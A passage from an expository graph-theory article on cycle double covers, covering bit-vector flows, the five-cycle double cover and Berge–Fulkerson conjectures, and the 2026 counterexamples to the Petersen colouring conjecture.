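Each edge of K3,3 may be a longer path in the graph, and all edges outside the subdivision have 00 in both rows. The testers add up to zero at every vertex, and each has dot product 0 with the label of its edge, so all the unknowns cancel. All three testers are nonzero only at a and t, and every other vertex contributes 0 to the right-hand side. At a, the tester of a1 and the label of a2 have dot product 01·01 = 1, so a contributes 1. At t, the new bits of all the labels are 00, so t contributes 0. The selected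 equations therefore add up to 0 = 1.

With three-bit vectors, the parity identity would rule out a vertex like t, which has three nonzero testers but contributes 0.

We can also see the contradiction on a surface. If the flow came from a double cover, the faces with a 1 in the first new bit would form a region whose border is the cycle a-1-s-3. A closed curve crosses the border of a region an even number of times. The cycle a-2-t-3 meets this border only along a3, so it can touch the border there but not cross it. For the same reason, a-1-t-3 cannot cross a-2-s-3 along a3. But the edges from a to 1 and 2 leave on opposite sides of a3, and so do the edges from 3 to s and t. Whichever sides they take, exactly one of the two crossings just ruled out must occur.

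Hušek and Šámal's experiments suggest that every nonplanar cubic graph, including snarks, has a four-bit flow with no solution, but they could not prove this. Three is the right number of bits for a general proof because snarks have no two-bit flows and a five-bit flow may have no solution.

### Five even subgraphs

Myriam Preissmann and Uldis Celmins independently conjectured in the early 1980s that every bridgeless graph has a 5-cycle double cover. Snarks have no such cover with fewer than five cycles. In September, Zerafa (2026) still described the conjecture as open in *A tris of perfect matchings in bridgeless claw-free cubic graphs*. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists results from an unreleased OpenAI model as of 7 October, and none of its 37 combinatorics titles names this conjecture or any of the other conjectures below.

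The 2026 proof shows that suitable vectors tᵥ exist, but gives no control over which of the eight names they produce. Hušek and Šámal determined when the names for a given flow can be limited to the five names 000, 001, 010, 011 and 100. Let F be the set of edges whose label begins with 1, M the set of edges labelled 100, and Z the set of ends of the edges in M. No two edges of M meet, because the third edge at their common vertex would be labelled 000.

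The flow comes from a double cover with these five names exactly when every connected piece left after deleting the edges of F contains an even number of vertices of Z.

Suppose such a cover exists. Only the name 100 begins with 1, so F is the even subgraph with that name. An edge of F has the label 100 exactly when its other name is 000, so M consists of the edges that F shares with the subgraph named 000. Let P be the remaining edges of the subgraph named 000. Every vertex has an even number of edges from M and P together, so the vertices with an odd number of edges from P are exactly those in Z. In any graph, each connected piece has an even number of vertices with an odd number of edges. Since P lies outside F, every piece therefore contains an even number of vertices of Z.

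For the converse, we pair up the vertices of Z within each piece, join each pair by a path, and let P be the symmetric difference of the paths. Each edge of F gets two names, 100 and the sum of 100 and the edge's label. For any other edge, exactly two pairs of names beginning with 0 sum to its label. The edge gets the pair containing 000 if it is in P, and the other pair if it is not. One can check that these names fit together at every vertex.

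The flow on the Petersen graph that came from six pentagons fails this test. F is the cycle 3, 4, 0, 0′, 2′, 4′, 1′, 3′, and M consists of the edge 34 and the spoke at 0. Deleting F leaves the spoke at 4 as a separate piece, which contains only one vertex of Z. But we can change the coordinates by replacing the bits (x, y, z) of each label with (x + z, x, y). F then becomes the cycle of length nine from the flow's other double cover, and M consists of the edge 01 and the spokes at 2 and 4. The pieces are now {1, 2}, {0, 4} and {2′, 4′}, which each contain two vertices of Z, and {0′, 1′, 3, 3′}, which contains none, so the new flow passes.

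The conjecture is therefore equivalent to the claim that every bridgeless cubic graph has a flow that passes the parity test. Kilpatrick and Jaeger's theorem guarantees a flow, but not one that passes this test. Ulyanov's theorem gives five even subgraphs by a different method, but only when the graph has a dominating cycle.

### Four perfect matchings in claw-free graphs

Hakobyan and Mkrtchyan proved in 2019 that the five-subgraph conjecture holds exactly when every bridgeless claw-free cubic graph has four perfect matchings that together cover all its edges. A graph is *claw-free* if no vertex has three neighbours with no edges between them.

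Suppose that a cubic graph G has a double cover D₁, …, D₅. Taking the symmetric difference of D₅ with each of the other four gives four even subgraphs. Each edge of D₅ lies in three of them, every other edge lies in two, and each pair of edges at a vertex occurs together in at least one. Replacing every vertex of G with a triangle gives a claw-free graph. Each of the four subgraphs gives a perfect matching of this new graph, which consists of the edges of G outside the subgraph and, in each triangle where only one of those edges ends, the triangle's opposite edge. Together, the four matchings cover every edge of the new graph. The steps also work in reverse, so four such matchings give a 5-cycle double cover of G.

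By Oum's classification, every other connected simple bridgeless claw-free cubic graph either has a three-edge-colouring or is obtained from one of these graphs by inserting copies of K4 minus an edge into edges of G. The four matchings extend to the inserted copies because each edge of G lies in one or two of the matchings.

Three matchings are easier to handle. Zerafa proved that every bridgeless claw-free cubic graph has three perfect matchings with no edge in all three. In the main step, the three bits of a nowhere-zero flow on G give three even subgraphs that together cover every edge. The same construction with triangles turns these subgraphs into three matchings with no edge in all three. In October 2026, Zhou and Wang proved in *Covering Bridgeless Claw-Free Cubic Graphs with Perfect Matchings* that five matchings always cover a bridgeless claw-free cubic graph, and that four can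 cover at least 299/315 (about 95%) of its edges. The five-subgraph conjecture requires four matchings that cover every edge.

### Berge–Fulkerson and the Petersen graph as a model

The Berge–Fulkerson conjecture states that every bridgeless cubic graph has six perfect matchings that together use each edge exactly twice. Any five of them cover every edge, so the conjecture implies that five perfect matchings are always enough to cover such a graph. Giuseppe Mazzuoccolo proved in 2011 that this apparently weaker statement, due to Claude Berge, is equivalent to the full conjecture. The Berge–Fulkerson conjecture would also extend Zerafa's theorem to all bridgeless cubic graphs, because no edge can lie in three of the six matchings.

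The even subgraphs in the 2026 proof can't all be obtained by removing perfect matchings. Removing a perfect matching leaves an even subgraph that passes through every vertex, but only three of the proof's eight names occur at each vertex, so five of its even subgraphs miss that vertex.

In 1988, Jaeger proposed a common explanation for this conjecture and the five-subgraph conjecture. A *Petersen colouring* maps the edges of a cubic graph to those of the Petersen graph so that the three edges at each vertex go to the three edges at some vertex of the Petersen graph. The edges that map into an even subgraph of the Petersen graph then form an even subgraph of the original graph, and the same holds for perfect matchings. The Petersen graph satisfies both conjectures, so any graph with a Petersen colouring does too. Jaeger conjectured that every bridgeless cubic graph has such a colouring.

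The Petersen colouring conjecture is false. Goedgebeur, Jooken and colleagues (2026), in *Disproving the Petersen Coloring Conjecture*, report that a 68-vertex counterexample appeared on X in July, credited to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, the model that proved the cycle double cover conjecture. Putman followed in August with *A 112-Vertex Counterexample to the Petersen Coloring Conjecture* (2026). Both disproofs relied on computation to rule out a Petersen colouring. By studying these graphs, Goedgebeur and colleagues found two 52-vertex counterexamples and proved by hand that neither has such a colouring.

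A counterexample to the Petersen colouring conjecture can be built from copies of the Petersen graph. Removing two adjacent vertices from the Petersen graph leaves a piece with eight vertices and four loose ends. Two such pieces, connected through one extra vertex, make a block with 17 vertices and five loose ends. Three of these blocks form a ring around a central vertex. Up to symmetry, a Petersen colouring can take only nine forms on the loose ends of a block, and no three of these forms fit together around the ring, so the graph has no Petersen colouring. A computer search of smaller graphs showed that any counterexample has at least 40 vertices.

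Goedgebeur and colleagues also checked by computer that their two graphs, the 68-vertex graph, and two 112-vertex graphs all satisfy the five-subgraph and Berge–Fulkerson conjectures. An earlier theorem also implies the Berge–Fulkerson result, because the graphs contain many cuts of four edges. The counterexamples therefore rule out a common route to the two conjectures but provide no evidence against either.

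### Covers with directions

Dan Archdeacon and Jaeger conjectured that every bridgeless graph has a directed double cover by at most five even subgraphs, in which the two subgraphs containing each edge traverse it in opposite directions. Numbering the subgraphs of such a cover gives a nowhere-zero flow modulo 5, so the conjecture would prove Tutte's 5-flow conjecture, which is also open. Even without the limit of five, the existence of directed double covers is only a conjecture.

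The 2026 proof adds bit vectors, for which plus and minus are the same, so its labels don't record direction. Its solutions can still describe directed covers. When we read a solution as a surface, the bit εₑ records whether the strip of surface along the edge e is twisted. The surface is orientable if we can choose a clockwise direction at every vertex so that no strip is twisted. A cubic graph with n vertices has 3n/2 bits εₑ, and the proof leaves them all free. On an orientable surface, n choices of direction determine all of them. Requiring an orientable surface therefore removes n/2 unknowns but no equations, and the parity identity no longer guarantees a solution.

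The two covers that come from the pentagon flow on the Petersen graph show the difference. The six pentagons form a projective plane, so we cannot direct them suitably. The other cover consists of five cycles, and it does have suitable directions:

- 0 → 1 → 2 → 2′ → 4′ → 4 → 0
- 1 → 0 → 0′ → 2′ → 2 → 3 → 4 → 4′ → 1′ → 1
- 2 → 1 → 1′ → 3′ → 3 → 2
- 4 → 3 → 3′ → 0′ → 0 → 4
- 2′ → 0′ → 3′ → 1′ → 4′ → 2′

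These cycles form a torus. The proof shows that the pentagon flow has a solution, but does not distinguish between the two kinds.

### The number of cycles in general graphs

Bondy also conjectured that every simple bridgeless graph with n vertices has a double cover with at most n − 1 cycles. Complete graphs need this many, because a double cover uses each of the n − 1 edges at a vertex twice, and each cycle through the vertex accounts for two of these 2(n − 1) uses. The restriction to simple graphs is necessary, because if two vertices are joined by m parallel edges, every cycle has length two and a double cover needs m cycles.

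MacGillivray and Seyffarth, in *Classes of line graphs with small cycle double covers*, list complete graphs, complete bipartite graphs, simple triangulations of surfaces and 4-connected planar graphs among the graphs known to have small cycle double covers. They add several classes of line graphs. The *line graph* of a graph has a vertex for each edge of the original and joins two vertices when the corresponding edges share an end. Their method turns a double cover of the original graph into one of its line graph. The number of cycles can grow with the number of *chords*, which are edges that join two vertices of a cycle but are not in the cycle, so they have to choose the first cover carefully. The 2026 proof provides an arbitrary double cover, which is not enough to give a small cover of the line graph.

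Lai, Yu and Zhang's bound for cubic graphs does not settle the general case either. If we replace every vertex of a graph with m edges by a small cycle, the resulting cubic graph has 2m vertices, so their theorem allows up to m cycles. For Kₙ, m is n(n − 1)/2, which is n/2 times Bondy's bound. Contracting the small cycles back to vertices can split cycles in the cover and increase the number further.
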